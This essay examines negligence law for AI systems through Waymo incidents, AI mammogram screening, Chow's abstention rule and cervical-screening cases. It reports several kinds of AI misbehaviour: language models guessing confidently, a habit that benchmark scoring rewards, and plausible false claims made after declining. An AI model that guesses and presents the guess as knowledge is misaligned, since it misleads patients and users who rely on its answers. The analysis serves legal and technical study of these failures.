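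On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several of them had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Later that month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

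"Careful and competent" can refer to how often a fleet injures people compared with good drivers, or to whether a good driver would have done what a particular car did. Waymo's cars can meet the first standard and fail the second, for example by trying to pass a police roadblock, which hardly any careful driver would do. The 2024 Act refers to a "level of safety", which suggests the first meaning, while a court hearing a claim about one crash would usually apply the second. An average over 270 million miles is also a poor measure of how the cars perform in freeway construction zones, which make up a tiny part of that total.

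### Why "better on average" does not settle the matter

In the hospital example, suppose the radiologists missed 9 of every 60 cancers (an invented figure) before the hospital bought the software. The software misses 6. Four cancers are so faint that both would miss them. The software therefore catches five cancers that the radiologists would have missed, and misses two that they would have caught.

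The hospital was right to count those five women when it decided whether to adopt the system. A court should count them too if the claim is that no careful hospital would have adopted it. But counting them does not rebut a claim that the hospital left out some further precaution. The system could have been better than radiologists on average and still have been easy to make safer, so its better average does not show that the hospital was not negligent.

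AI systems make some errors that no person would make. Suppose one of the two extra misses is a large, obvious tumour that the software overlooked because of a skin marker. The total number of misses is still lower than before, but an error like that suggests a specific fault that simple tests might have found. A court should therefore ask whether anyone tested the software on scans with skin markers. The error doesn't prove negligence, because a mistake that looks absurd to a person isn't necessarily easy to foresee.

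A software fault also affects every hospital using the system at the same time. Suppose 100 hospitals like this one use it and see 6,000 cancers a year between them. Radiologists would miss 900 of these cancers, and the software misses 600. If there is also a 1% chance each year that a faulty update makes the software miss another 2,000, the expected number of misses rises only to 620, still far below 900. But in a year with a faulty update, the software misses 2,600. Thousands of radiologists working separately would hardly ever all get worse in the same month. If the developer could have caught the fault by running the update on a few thousand old scans before release, the developer was careless to skip that test, however well the software performs on average over the long run.

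The third problem is that the system harms some people whom a human would have spared. Two women in the example are worse off because the hospital made the change. That may be acceptable for the sake of sparing five others if such victims are scattered at random, but it is harder to accept if they belong to one group. Suppose that 20 of the 60 cancers are in women with dense breasts. Radiologists miss 4 of those and 5 of the other 40. The software misses 5 of the 20 and only 1 of the 40. It misses fewer cancers overall, 6 instead of 9, but more in women with dense breasts. The hospital could have sent those women's scans to radiologists and let the software handle the rest, which would have cut the total to 5. Once someone has found the pattern, the hospital cannot defend its choice by citing the software's better average, since a safer arrangement was available.

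A serious objection is that rejecting a system for its unusual errors can cause more harm than using it. Every year that the 100 hospitals wait for a better system, their radiologists miss 300 more cancers than the present one would. If courts make developers pay for each unusual error and give them no credit for the ordinary errors they prevent, a safer system can cost more to run than a more dangerous one, and hospitals will keep the dangerous one. If Waymo's figure is right, its cars would have 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers have, so taking them off all roads because of a strange incident would probably cause more injuries than it prevented.

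That is a strong argument against banning a system, or holding it to the standard of the best practitioner, because of a few bizarre mistakes. It is a much weaker argument against liability for skipping an easy precaution. Testing an update on old scans delays it by days, and sending dense-breast scans to a radiologist still lets the software read the rest. California's response fits this distinction, since it kept the cars off the roads where the fault had appeared but left them on the streets that presumably supplied most of the evidence of their safety. If the only way to avoid bizarre errors is to withdraw a system that saves more people than it harms, it is better to leave the system in use. The law could still compensate the people the system injures, but that would mean choosing strict liability, which does not depend on anyone's carelessness.

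### When better AI raises the standard for people

So far, human performance has been the standard for judging AI. But if AI improves enough, a patient may sue a doctor for not using it or for ignoring its answer.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement accepts the first kind of claim. According to Clyde & Co, its example is a radiologist who doesn't use an AI system that is effective at finding tumours. A court might criticise that decision, especially if the decision could not withstand the logical scrutiny that *Bolitho* requires. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the point more narrowly, as a failure to adopt tools that have become standard professional practice.

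Those are different triggers, because a duty that begins only when most radiologists use a tool protects the members of a profession that is slow to change. If the duty instead begins when refusing the tool no longer makes sense, a court can act earlier, as Judge Hand did over the tugs without radios. English courts can do this under *Bolitho*, and Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands HA* (1999) as a case where a court did so when examining a failure to use available diagnostic technology. But English courts have used this power sparingly, so the duty will probably follow professional custom or official guidance.

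Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that better average performance is not enough to create a duty. Negligence depends on what it was reasonable for a doctor to do with the information available, and a high average score only partly determines that. The system may be less reliable for a particular patient's group, and the doctor may have no way to find out. It may also outperform the average doctor but not the one treating the patient. Berz fears that a law based on averages would allow harm to minorities so that everyone else could benefit.

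Berz therefore proposes three conditions for a duty to use a system:

- Regulators have approved it.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to England's health service, has endorsed it for the purpose.
- Doctors can find out what it is for, what data it learned from and where it performs badly.

When all three hold, a doctor who does not use the system has to explain why. Good explanations would include the patient's refusal or a condition outside what the system was designed for, but not unease about computers. In Berz's scheme, a doctor has a duty to follow a particular answer only if the doctor can also understand in clinical terms why the system gave it.

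The argument about minorities is the strongest part of this, and it fits the example of dense breasts. The point about the individual doctor is weaker. Berz accepts that the standard of care is objective, so a doctor who claims to be better than a well-tested system should need evidence, such as an audited record of results, because many doctors would sincerely make that claim and be wrong. The demand for an explanation also seems too strict in some cases. If an opaque system has repeatedly found cancers that radiologists missed, a careful radiologist who reads the scan differently has a reason to order an ultrasound, even without knowing what the system detected. A court could require that smaller step without requiring the radiologist to treat the patient on the system's result alone.

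A precaution has to prevent harm as well as be cheap. The language model in the Kenyan trial cost about four US cents per patient, but Agweyu and colleagues could not show that it reduced treatment failures. A clinic that declined to install it after reading their results would not be careless.

Breast screening is a closer case. A hospital that still has two radiologists read every mammogram can point out that the Swedish trial did not measure deaths, and that reasonable specialists may want longer follow-up. That should be enough for now under *Bolam*, but double reading will become harder to defend if later results are good and NICE or a similar body recommends AI support. A duty to use AI does not help the hospital in the running case, because the taskforce's example is a radiologist who should have used AI, not a hospital that should have removed the radiologist. Berz also warns that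 relying on AI is riskier where its main purpose is to save time.

The human standard could also fall. Sánchez reports a before-and-after study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera. After doctors began using AI routinely, the share of their unassisted examinations that found precancerous growths dropped from 28.4% to 22.4%. A single study of that design can't show that AI caused the drop. But if reliance on software does erode skill, the software will look better each year compared with doctors, even if it has not improved. A hospital should therefore measure its radiologists' performance before it introduces the system and keep those results as the standard for comparison.

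## How a system can decline to answer

A radiologist who can't tell whether a shadow is a cancer can show the scan to a colleague or order an ultrasound. Developers can give software a similar option, called abstention, in which the system declines to answer and instead refers the case to a person, asks for more information or says it does not know. The hospital's mammogram system already abstains whenever it sends a scan to a radiologist instead of clearing it. How often it should abstain depends on the burden of a referral and the harm of a wrong all-clear.

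### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule for character-recognition machines in 1957 and developed it in a 1970 paper. A system should decline when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from declining. The expected loss from answering is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong answer. So if *c* is the loss from declining as a fraction of the loss from an error, the system should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which *c* is 0.2. A system facing a yes-or-no question then answers yes if the chance of yes is above 80%, no if it is below 20%, and declines in between.

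To use new invented figures, suppose the hospital screens 10,000 women. The chance of cancer is 0.05% for 9,000 of the scans and 1% for the other 1,000. A missed cancer costs $100,000 and a referral costs $200. The radiologist finds every cancer in the scans she receives.

| Policy | Scans referred | Cancers missed | Cost of referrals | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every scan | 0 | 14.5 | $0 | $1,450,000 | $1,450,000 |
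| Refer every scan | 10,000 | 0 | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Refer only the riskier 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.5 | $200,000 | $450,000 | $650,000 |

Clearing a scan from the riskier group costs an expected $1,000, five times the $200 cost of referring it. Clearing one of the other scans costs an expected $50, a quarter of the referral cost. The two costs are equal at a 0.2% chance of cancer ($200 divided by $100,000), so that is the cut-off. The system refers all 1,000 riskier scans even though 990 of those women are healthy.

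The best policy depends on the cost assigned to a missed cancer. Referring only the riskier group is cheapest when that cost is between $20,000 and $400,000. At $500,000, the figure used for a serious delay in an earlier example, the hospital should refer every scan. The assumption that the radiologist is perfect matters less. If she misses 15% of the cancers she sees, the cut-off rises to about 0.24% and the cheapest policy costs $800,000, but that policy is still to refer the riskier 1,000 scans.

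The cost of a referral can also vary from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. If radiologists are so overloaded that each referral costs $1,200 in delays to other patients, the cut-off rises to 1.2%, and the system should clear even the riskier group. This is awkward because a hospital that cut its radiology staff could then use the rule to justify clearing more scans without a radiologist.

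### Error and coverage

People often disagree about these penalties, so engineers also describe abstention without them. They rank cases by the system's confidence, let it answer a growing share of them, starting with those it is most confident about, and plot the error rate among the answered cases against that share, known as coverage. This is usually called selective prediction. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) describes the work of El-Yaniv and Wiener, who called it selective classification.

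The hospital's three thresholds from the start of the running case, when 60 of 10,000 women had cancer, give three points on such a curve. The first row adds a system that never abstains.

| Threshold | Coverage | Cancers among the cleared scans | Error rate among the cleared scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clear every scan) | 100% | 60 | 0.60% |
| High | 97.0% | 12 | 0.12% |
| Middle | 94.5% | 6 | 0.06% |
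| Low | 89.5% | 3 | 0.03% |

The error rate here is the false omission rate. Most of the benefit comes from the first 300 referrals, which remove 48 of the 60 cancers from the cleared group. The curve also shows why an error rate means little without the coverage. A developer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.03% for a system that hands over one scan in ten, while a competitor using the same software with a higher threshold would report 0.12%.

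Abstention helps only if the system picks the right cases. If the hospital in the referral example referred 1,000 scans at random instead of the 1,000 higher-risk ones, the error rate among the cleared scans would stay at 0.145%. The total cost would be about $1.5 million, slightly more than if it referred none. Even good selection leaves some irreducible error, here the 4.5 cancers expected among the 9,000 lower-risk scans.

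### Calibration and unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule requires probabilities, and a system's confidence score is only an estimate of one. A system is calibrated if its estimates match what happens, so that among the scans it gives a 1% chance of cancer, about one in 100 comes from a patient who has cancer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are significantly wrong.

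A system can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the software gives every woman in the riskier group a higher score than every other woman, but understates all the risks tenfold. It gives the riskier scans a 0.1% chance of cancer, which is below the cut-off, so it clears all 10,000 and costs the hospital $1.45 million instead of $650,000. Its curve of error against coverage would still look as good, because the curve depends only on the ranking. Conversely, a system that gave every scan the average risk of 0.145% would be calibrated overall but unable to rank the scans, and it would also clear everybody.

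Smaller errors may do no harm, because the estimate only has to fall on the right side of the cut-off. Software that halved every risk would still refer the right scans. The estimates near the cut-off matter most, and a hospital will have trouble checking them when the disease is rare. A hospital that follows 1,000 women whose true risk is 0.2% should expect two cancers, but about one time in seven it will find none.

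Calibration also holds only for cases like the ones the developer tested. The software scores every image, even one unlike anything in its training data, and may still give such an image a confident score. Suppose that half of the 1,000 riskier scans come from a new scanner that smooths away faint tumours, and the software gives them a 0.05% chance of cancer. It now clears 9,500 scans. Its scores imply 4.75 missed cancers, but the true expected number is 9.5. Referrals fall by half and coverage rises from 90% to 95%, so the system seems more efficient to the hospital's managers.

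The hospital needs a check that doesn't depend on the scores, because the scores themselves are wrong and adjusting the cut-off would do little to fix that. Using only a list of the scanners on which the system has been tested, it could refer every scan from any other scanner. The developer could also add a second program that measures how much an image differs from the training images. That would catch some surprises that the list can't, such as an unusual implant, but not all.

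### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know", leaving out a doubtful detail or asking a question. Often it instead produces a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

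Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that assigns probabilities to statements can also be used to classify them, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is high enough. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on this classification. The proof assumes that plausible false statements far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, and that the model is roughly calibrated. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has not learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

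Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the score and sometimes raises it. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the others has a 10% chance of being right. The model that admits ignorance scores 60, while the one that always guesses scores about 64 and gives about 36 wrong answers. A developer that trains for high scores will end up with something like the model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank an honest "I don't know" below an answer containing hallucinations.

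They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold, *t*, and that a wrong answer should lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from giving it. That is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model gains by answering only when it is confident enough. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) At the 75% threshold, the guessing model's score in the example falls from 64 to −44, while the honest one keeps its 60.

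This is Chow's rule applied to an exam, with *c* equal to 1 − *t*. These penalties are mild compared with the one implied by the referral example. There, the software should clear a scan only if the chance that the woman is healthy is above 99.8%, which corresponds to a penalty of 499 points.

Kalai and colleagues want the change made in the mainstream tests on which developers compete, because a separate hallucination test would have too little influence. An auditor could then raise the threshold and check whether the model declines more often. Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme treats all errors as equally serious. Giving a model a search engine does not remove the problem, because under the usual scoring the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

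The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much guessing it causes. A developer can train a model to decline regardless of what the popular tests reward, and recent measurements suggest that some developers have.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests their factual knowledge in fields that include law, health and software. Models must answer without search tools, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues explain in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise declining, so a model gains by answering when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

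Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", intended to show how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and unattempted questions. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

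These rates leave out the questions a model answers correctly. The table shows roughly what happened to every 100 questions, calculated from the firm's accuracy figures and net scores.

| Model | Guessing rate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
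| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

The models differ in how often they answer and how often they are wrong, and the best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Carbon gets ten more questions right than Argon and about two and a half more wrong. It is therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right answer does good, which will often be true of medical advice. Opus 5.5 gets the most right, but Argon is the better choice of the two once a wrong answer does slightly more harm than a right answer does good.

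A low guessing rate does not show that a model knows much. Before Artificial Analysis updated its questions in October, the lowest rate in its ranking, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported 15% for Argon on the older set, nearly four times its rate on the new one. The rate is only a rough measure of guessing, because lucky guesses count as right answers and sincere mistakes count as guesses.

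Other developers' figures may not be comparable at all. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% on the older version of its own test. The companies were presumably counting different things under the same name. A hospital that reads "2% hallucination rate" in a brochure should therefore ask what the other 98% consists of.

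Developers can reduce guessing, but the reduction doesn't always last. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-6 Astra's predecessor to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. On the updated questions, it then rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Mainstream scoring has moved a little in the direction Kalai and colleagues wanted. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) described an overall index in which avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the total, but accuracy on the same test counts for 10%.

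In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older, small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave an acceptable description of 38.8% of the subjects they were asked about. Llama was wrong about 30% of them and Gemma about 59%, because Llama declined nearly a third of the questions and Gemma hardly any. Some other models declined about half, which makes a model much less useful.

### Abstention in medicine

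Advising a patient whose history is incomplete is very different from recalling facts. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that problem, using multiple-choice questions from American medical licensing exams and from a set of clinical reasoning questions. Each question had four versions: the original, the original with an added option to abstain, a version from which another language model had removed key details, and that shortened version with the option to abstain.

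Even very accurate models often failed to abstain when they were uncertain. Adding an explicit option to abstain generally raised their measured uncertainty and made them more likely to abstain, but removing key facts had a much smaller effect. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining, and neither worked examples nor step-by-step reasoning helped much. This is worrying because a missing fact is a much better reason to abstain than the presence of an option to do so. Developers can still easily apply the finding by building an explicit "not enough information" option into their products.

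The results apply to models that are now old, such as GPT-4.1. The shortened questions are also an imperfect test, because a language model chose which details to remove and a good doctor might still have answered some of the questions. A high abstention rate is good only if the model abstains on the questions it would have got wrong.

Machcha and colleagues measured uncertainty by conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of plausible answers instead of one. They used 30% of the questions to find how large the set had to be to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, then applied the same standard to the rest. A set with one answer means the model is confident, and a set with several means it should abstain. The 90% guarantee is an average over questions like those in the first group, so it can fail on unfamiliar cases, as any other confidence score can.

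A hospital may also be unable to use this method on the model it has bought. The version Machcha and colleagues used requires the probabilities the model assigns to each possible answer. OpenAI does not disclose these for its reasoning models, so they had to leave those models out of part of the study. A hospital using such a model could prompt it for a confidence estimate, or repeat a question and compare the answers, but the hospital would need to test whether either signal predicts errors on its own patients.

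A reply that declines to answer can still mislead. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models with questions about things that do not exist and checked 64 replies that correctly abstained. In 11 of them (17%), the model went on to make a false claim about something related. A medical chatbot could similarly decline to name a patient's illness and then give the wrong dose for a painkiller, so a test that counts every refusal as safe will overstate how safe the system is.

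## When answering instead of declining is a breach

The screeners who read cervical smears in England around 1990 had much the same options as the hospital's software. They could clear a smear themselves or pass it to someone more skilled. Three women developed cancer after screeners cleared their smears, and the courts had to decide when a screener had a legal duty to pass a smear on. Their decision is probably the closest precedent for an AI system that should have abstained.

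### The rule for doubtful smears

In *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), the England and Wales Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence over four smears from 1989 to 1992. Screeners usually examined six to eight slides an hour. They could report a smear they thought normal as negative without asking anyone, but if they suspected an abnormality, they had to pass the slide to a checker, who could pass it on to a pathologist. If doubt remained after all three had looked, they reported the smear as "borderline" and the woman came back for another test within a year.

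The trial judge had to answer three questions about each slide:

1. What was there to see?
2. Could a screener taking reasonable care have failed to see it?
3. Could a competent screener who saw it have treated the slide as negative?

The first is a question of fact, so the *Bolam* test does not apply. A judge answers it on the balance of probabilities, even when eminent pathologists disagree. The other two depend partly on what the profession expected of screeners at the time, so *Bolam* is relevant to them.

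The experts on both sides agreed that a screener should pass a doubtful slide on. When the judge asked Dr Elizabeth Hudson, an expert for the health authority, whether a screener should pass on "anything short of absolute confidence within the normal range", she said yes. The Court of Appeal described "absolute confidence" as shorthand for an approach that all the experts endorsed. The courts therefore held the screeners to their own profession's rule.

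The experts agreed that Mrs Penney's slide was "not a normal slide" and that it contained four or five groups of inflamed cells with an altered appearance. The changes might have been precancerous or a harmless reaction, and nobody suggested that a screener could tell which. The health authority's experts still thought that a competent screener in 1993 could have called the slide negative. The judge found that opinion illogical in the *Bolitho* sense. If screeners had to refer anything doubtful, and this screener could not rule out a precancerous change, the slide had to be classed as at least "borderline".

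The two slides of another claimant, Mrs Palmer, are even more relevant to software. The judge did not accept that a screener should have recognised the cells on the first slide as possibly abnormal. He still found a breach, because a careful screener would have noticed the cells and, lacking the training to assess them, passed the slide on. The experts' opinions of the second slide ranged from "negative" to "urgent referral absolutely mandatory". The Court of Appeal thought this disagreement underlined that no screener could treat the cells as harmless.

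In *Maynard*, disagreement among experts protected the doctors. Here it counted against the screener, because the profession's rule was to refer doubtful slides and disagreement among experts is evidence of doubt. A developer could apply this by running two separately trained models and referring every scan on which their results differ. Courts should be more cautious about treating disagreement as evidence of doubt, because the parties to a lawsuit usually call experts who disagree.

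### Why an accepted error rate was no excuse

National standards published in 1996 expected screeners to detect 85–95% of abnormal smears, so a good screener could miss 5–15% of them. The Court of Appeal saw no conflict between those figures and the finding of negligence. An agreed background report for the trial said that competent screeners will inevitably miss some subtle abnormalities, or small numbers of abnormal cells, but should not miss significant numbers of them.

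Suppose a laboratory receives 100 abnormal smears and misses ten. Nine contain a few scattered abnormal cells that a careful screener could overlook, but the tenth contains several obvious groups of them. The laboratory's error rate meets the national standard, but the laboratory was still negligent in missing the tenth smear. The standard reflects how many misses to expect from competent screeners, and a competent screener would not have missed those groups.

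The hospital in the mammogram case is in the same position. Its software misses 10% of cancers, which is in the middle of the range for smears. That miss rate helps the hospital answer a claim that nobody should have used the software at all. It does not help much if the woman can point to something about her own scan that should have sent it to a radiologist. She does need such evidence, because the Court of Appeal also made clear that a later cancer does not prove that a negative report was negligent.

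The judges also weighed misses against needless referrals. A missed abnormality could kill the patient. A needless referral did her no harm if the checker corrected it. If the checker didn't, she faced anxiety and a repeat smear, which the Court of Appeal called "a small price to pay". The judges were not persuaded by the health authority's argument that referring every doubtful smear would clog the programme and distress many women for nothing.

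### Competent readers can disagree about doubt

A 1999 newspaper headline read "Ruling may destroy screening programme", according to Business Post's *The Morrissey judgment and the 'absolute confidence' test*. Irish doctors made similar predictions twenty years later. Quest Diagnostics in 2009 and Medlab Pathology in 2012 had reported Ruth Morrissey's smears as negative, and in 2014 she learned she had cervical cancer. The High Court awarded her and her husband about €2.1 million in 2019, using the "absolute confidence" approach from *Penney*. Medical bodies feared that every miss would now count as negligence.

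The High Court's findings do not support that reading. *In pursuit of absolute confidence* (Reilly, 2020) sets them out slide by slide. A competent screener should have seen the abnormal cells on the 2009 slide, so Quest's screener was negligent. The 2012 slide also contained abnormal cells, but they were hard to distinguish from the normal ones, and a careful screener could have missed them. Medlab was not at fault for missing them, but it was at fault for not testing whether the slide was adequate in the way the preparation method required.

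The Supreme Court dismissed the main appeals in March 2020. The Irish Times' *'Doomsday predictions' over court approach to cervical case dismissed* reports that Chief Justice Frank Clarke held that a profession's "standard of approach" is a matter of fact, which experts have to prove. The legal test is still the one in *Dunne*. Screeners had a rule against giving a clear result when in doubt, so the court applied it, though competent screeners could still disagree about whether a slide raised any doubt. Clarke added that British programmes applied the same standard without becoming unworkable.

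The finding about adequacy is the most useful part of *Morrissey* for AI. A faint cancer is difficult to recognise, and even a carefully built system will sometimes miss one. It is much easier to check whether an image is sharp, complete and from a scanner on which the developer has tested the system. This check does not depend on the system's ability to recognise cancer, so a developer or hospital has little excuse for omitting it.

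In one of two mammogram claims that Irish judges have since decided, Siobhán Freeney argued that the "no doubt" rule should apply to the radiologists who had cleared her in 2015. Ms Justice Hyland refused because, as Mason Hayes & Curran's *Healthcare update* explains, *Morrissey* had described the practice of people who read smears, and radiologists might work differently. Freeney lost because, on the evidence, the features on her scan were normal or benign and looked suspicious only in hindsight.

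Aine McSweeney, a nurse, sued over two mammograms that a hospital had reported as benign. In 2026 a judge ruled that the first report, from October 2020, was not a breach, because her early calcium deposits then looked the same as harmless ones. But the judge found that by January 2022 the radiologist should at least have called the findings "indeterminate" and recalled her. Western People's *Nurse who sued HSE over alleged cancer diagnosis delay wins significant part* quotes the judge as saying that calling them benign "fell outside the range of acceptable professional judgment". The cancer was probably visible on both scans, but the hospital was liable only for the second, because a careful reader would have had enough doubt to act on it.

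### Doctors who should ask for help

Doctors have a similar duty outside screening. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), a junior doctor caring for a premature baby put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings misleading. He asked a senior registrar to check, and the registrar missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal made no allowance for the junior doctor's inexperience, but held that he had met the standard of care by asking for help. The registrar was the one in breach. (The House of Lords later ordered a new trial on causation.)

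On that reasoning, software that refers a doubtful scan to a radiologist generally meets the standard of care, even if the radiologist then misreads the scan, and any breach is the radiologist's. This gives developers an incentive to make software that refers too many scans, which also causes harm.

Under California's standard jury instructions, a doctor who does not refer a patient to a specialist is negligent if a reasonably careful doctor would have done so, unless the doctor treated the patient as skilfully and carefully as a reasonable specialist would have. This is a sensible rule for AI too. If a hospital's software clears a scan that should have gone to a radiologist, the hospital should escape liability only if a careful radiologist would also have cleared it.

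The duty to reconsider can also arise later. In an Irish case from 2025, a hospital failed to diagnose a rare but treatable condition during a 42-day stay. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reports that the judge expected doctors to change their minds as the evidence changed, though not to be infallible or to recognise a rare disease at once. Similarly, when a chatbot advises someone over several days, repeating an initially reasonable answer may be unreasonable after new symptoms appear.

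The comparison with doctors is imperfect because a junior doctor usually has some idea of what he doesn't know, while software has only the checks that its developer built and the hospital switched on. The duty to recognise the software's limits therefore has to fall on the developer and the hospital.

### Four conditions for a breach

Taken together, these cases suggest that a court could plausibly find a breach where an AI system gave an answer and four conditions held:

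- **Doubt was detectable.** Before anyone knew the outcome, a reasonable check would have shown that the answer was unreliable. The score might have been close to the threshold, the image might have come from an untested scanner, or a patient might have left out a crucial fact.
- **A safer route existed.** A radiologist could have looked at the scan, the hospital could have repeated it, or the system could have asked a question.
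- **Declining was affordable.** The expected harm of answering exceeded the cost of declining, including delay to other patients.
- **The system answered anyway.** It gave the result as if there were no special reason to doubt it.

The claimant would still have to prove that declining would have helped her. If the radiologist would also have cleared the scan, the claim fails for lack of causation.

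"Absolute confidence" cannot be the test for software that works with probabilities. Every scan has some chance of showing a cancer, even if it is only 0.01%, so applying the rule literally would send every scan to a radiologist. The phrase caused trouble even when applied to people, and RTÉ reports that Chief Justice Clarke thought it might have created more confusion than clarity. For software, a court needs to identify the level of doubt at which a careful hospital would act. A good starting point is the cut-off in Chow's rule, which was a 0.2% chance of cancer in the earlier referral example.

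The cut-off depends on disputed estimates of harm and cost, and reasonable hospitals could choose 0.1% or 0.4%. The difference between 0.19% and 0.21% doubt should therefore not decide whether answering was negligent. The case for breach becomes strong only when the doubt was well above any cut-off a careful hospital could defend.

The courts in *Penney* and *Morrissey* relied on a professional rule, but there may be no such rule for software that clears scans alone. The woman's lawyer should look for one in the defendants' documents. If the developer advises hospitals in its manual to refer images from untested scanners, the hospital will struggle to explain why it did not refer them. A developer might respond by omitting this advice, but then it would have to explain why it sold a system for unsupervised use without deciding when the system should abstain.

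### The developer, the hospital and the user

The same unsafe answer can result from different people's decisions. Suppose the developer's tests showed that scans scoring just below the factory threshold had a 0.8% chance of cancer, but its sales team kept that threshold because customers wanted software that cleared at least 94% of scans. The developer then knew about the doubt, knew that hospitals employ radiologists, and chose coverage over safety. It would have a much better defence if it had given hospitals the figures and let them choose the threshold, although a hospital that couldn't judge the figures would still depend on the developer's default.

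Now suppose the developer did its job, and the software marks some scans as uncertain and queues them for a radiologist. The hospital is short of radiologists, so it changes the settings to clear any scan that nobody has read within two weeks. This is like dismissing the checkers and telling the screeners to report every doubtful smear as negative. The hospital cannot blame the software, which did abstain.

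The hospital would say it could not afford more radiologists. A court should ask what a reasonably run hospital of that kind could have provided, so that a hospital cannot lower its own standard of care by cutting staff. Even with no spare radiologist, the hospital could have sent a different letter, telling the woman that nobody had been able to read her scan reliably and offering another appointment. That letter would have cost very little and left her with a reason to keep asking.

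Irish law recognises a non-delegable duty like the one in *Woodland*. In *Morrissey*, the Supreme Court held that the Health Service Executive owed this duty to the women in its screening programme, even though private laboratories read the slides.

In another version of the case, the software sends the scan to a radiologist with a warning that it could not reach a reliable result, and she approves the all-clear without looking at the scan. As the user, she is probably in breach, because looking was her job and the warning gave her a particular reason to do it. Berz would not usually require doctors to follow an AI system's diagnosis unless they can understand the reasons for it, but could accept this conclusion because it only requires the radiologist to look at the scan, not to believe the software has found a cancer.

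A warning does not always require action, though. In Freeney's case, a radiographer noted a lump that Freeney mentioned during her screening. The judge found that it was a lump she already had, and that the radiologists had used proper clinical judgement in deciding that it did not warrant a recall. A user who considers a warning and dismisses it for a sound reason has taken care. If the software attaches a warning to half of all scans, users will predictably stop reading the warnings, and more of the fault then lies with whoever designed them.

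### The mammogram case with more doubt and with less

The woman's prospects depend heavily on what the software or the hospital could have detected before sending her letter. The figures below are invented. As before, a referral costs $200, a missed cancer does $100,000 of harm, and the radiologist finds every cancer that reaches her.

In the first version, the software estimated a 0.8% chance of cancer, and a separate check marked the image as unlike those in the training data. The hospital had turned off automatic referral for such images. Clearing the scan had an expected cost of $800, four times the cost of referring it. If 150 of every 10,000 scans were like hers, referring them all would cost $30,000, find 1.2 cancers on average, and prevent $120,000 of expected harm. Radiologists would read 700 scans instead of 550. All four conditions hold, so the hospital would need an unusually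 good explanation for turning off referral.

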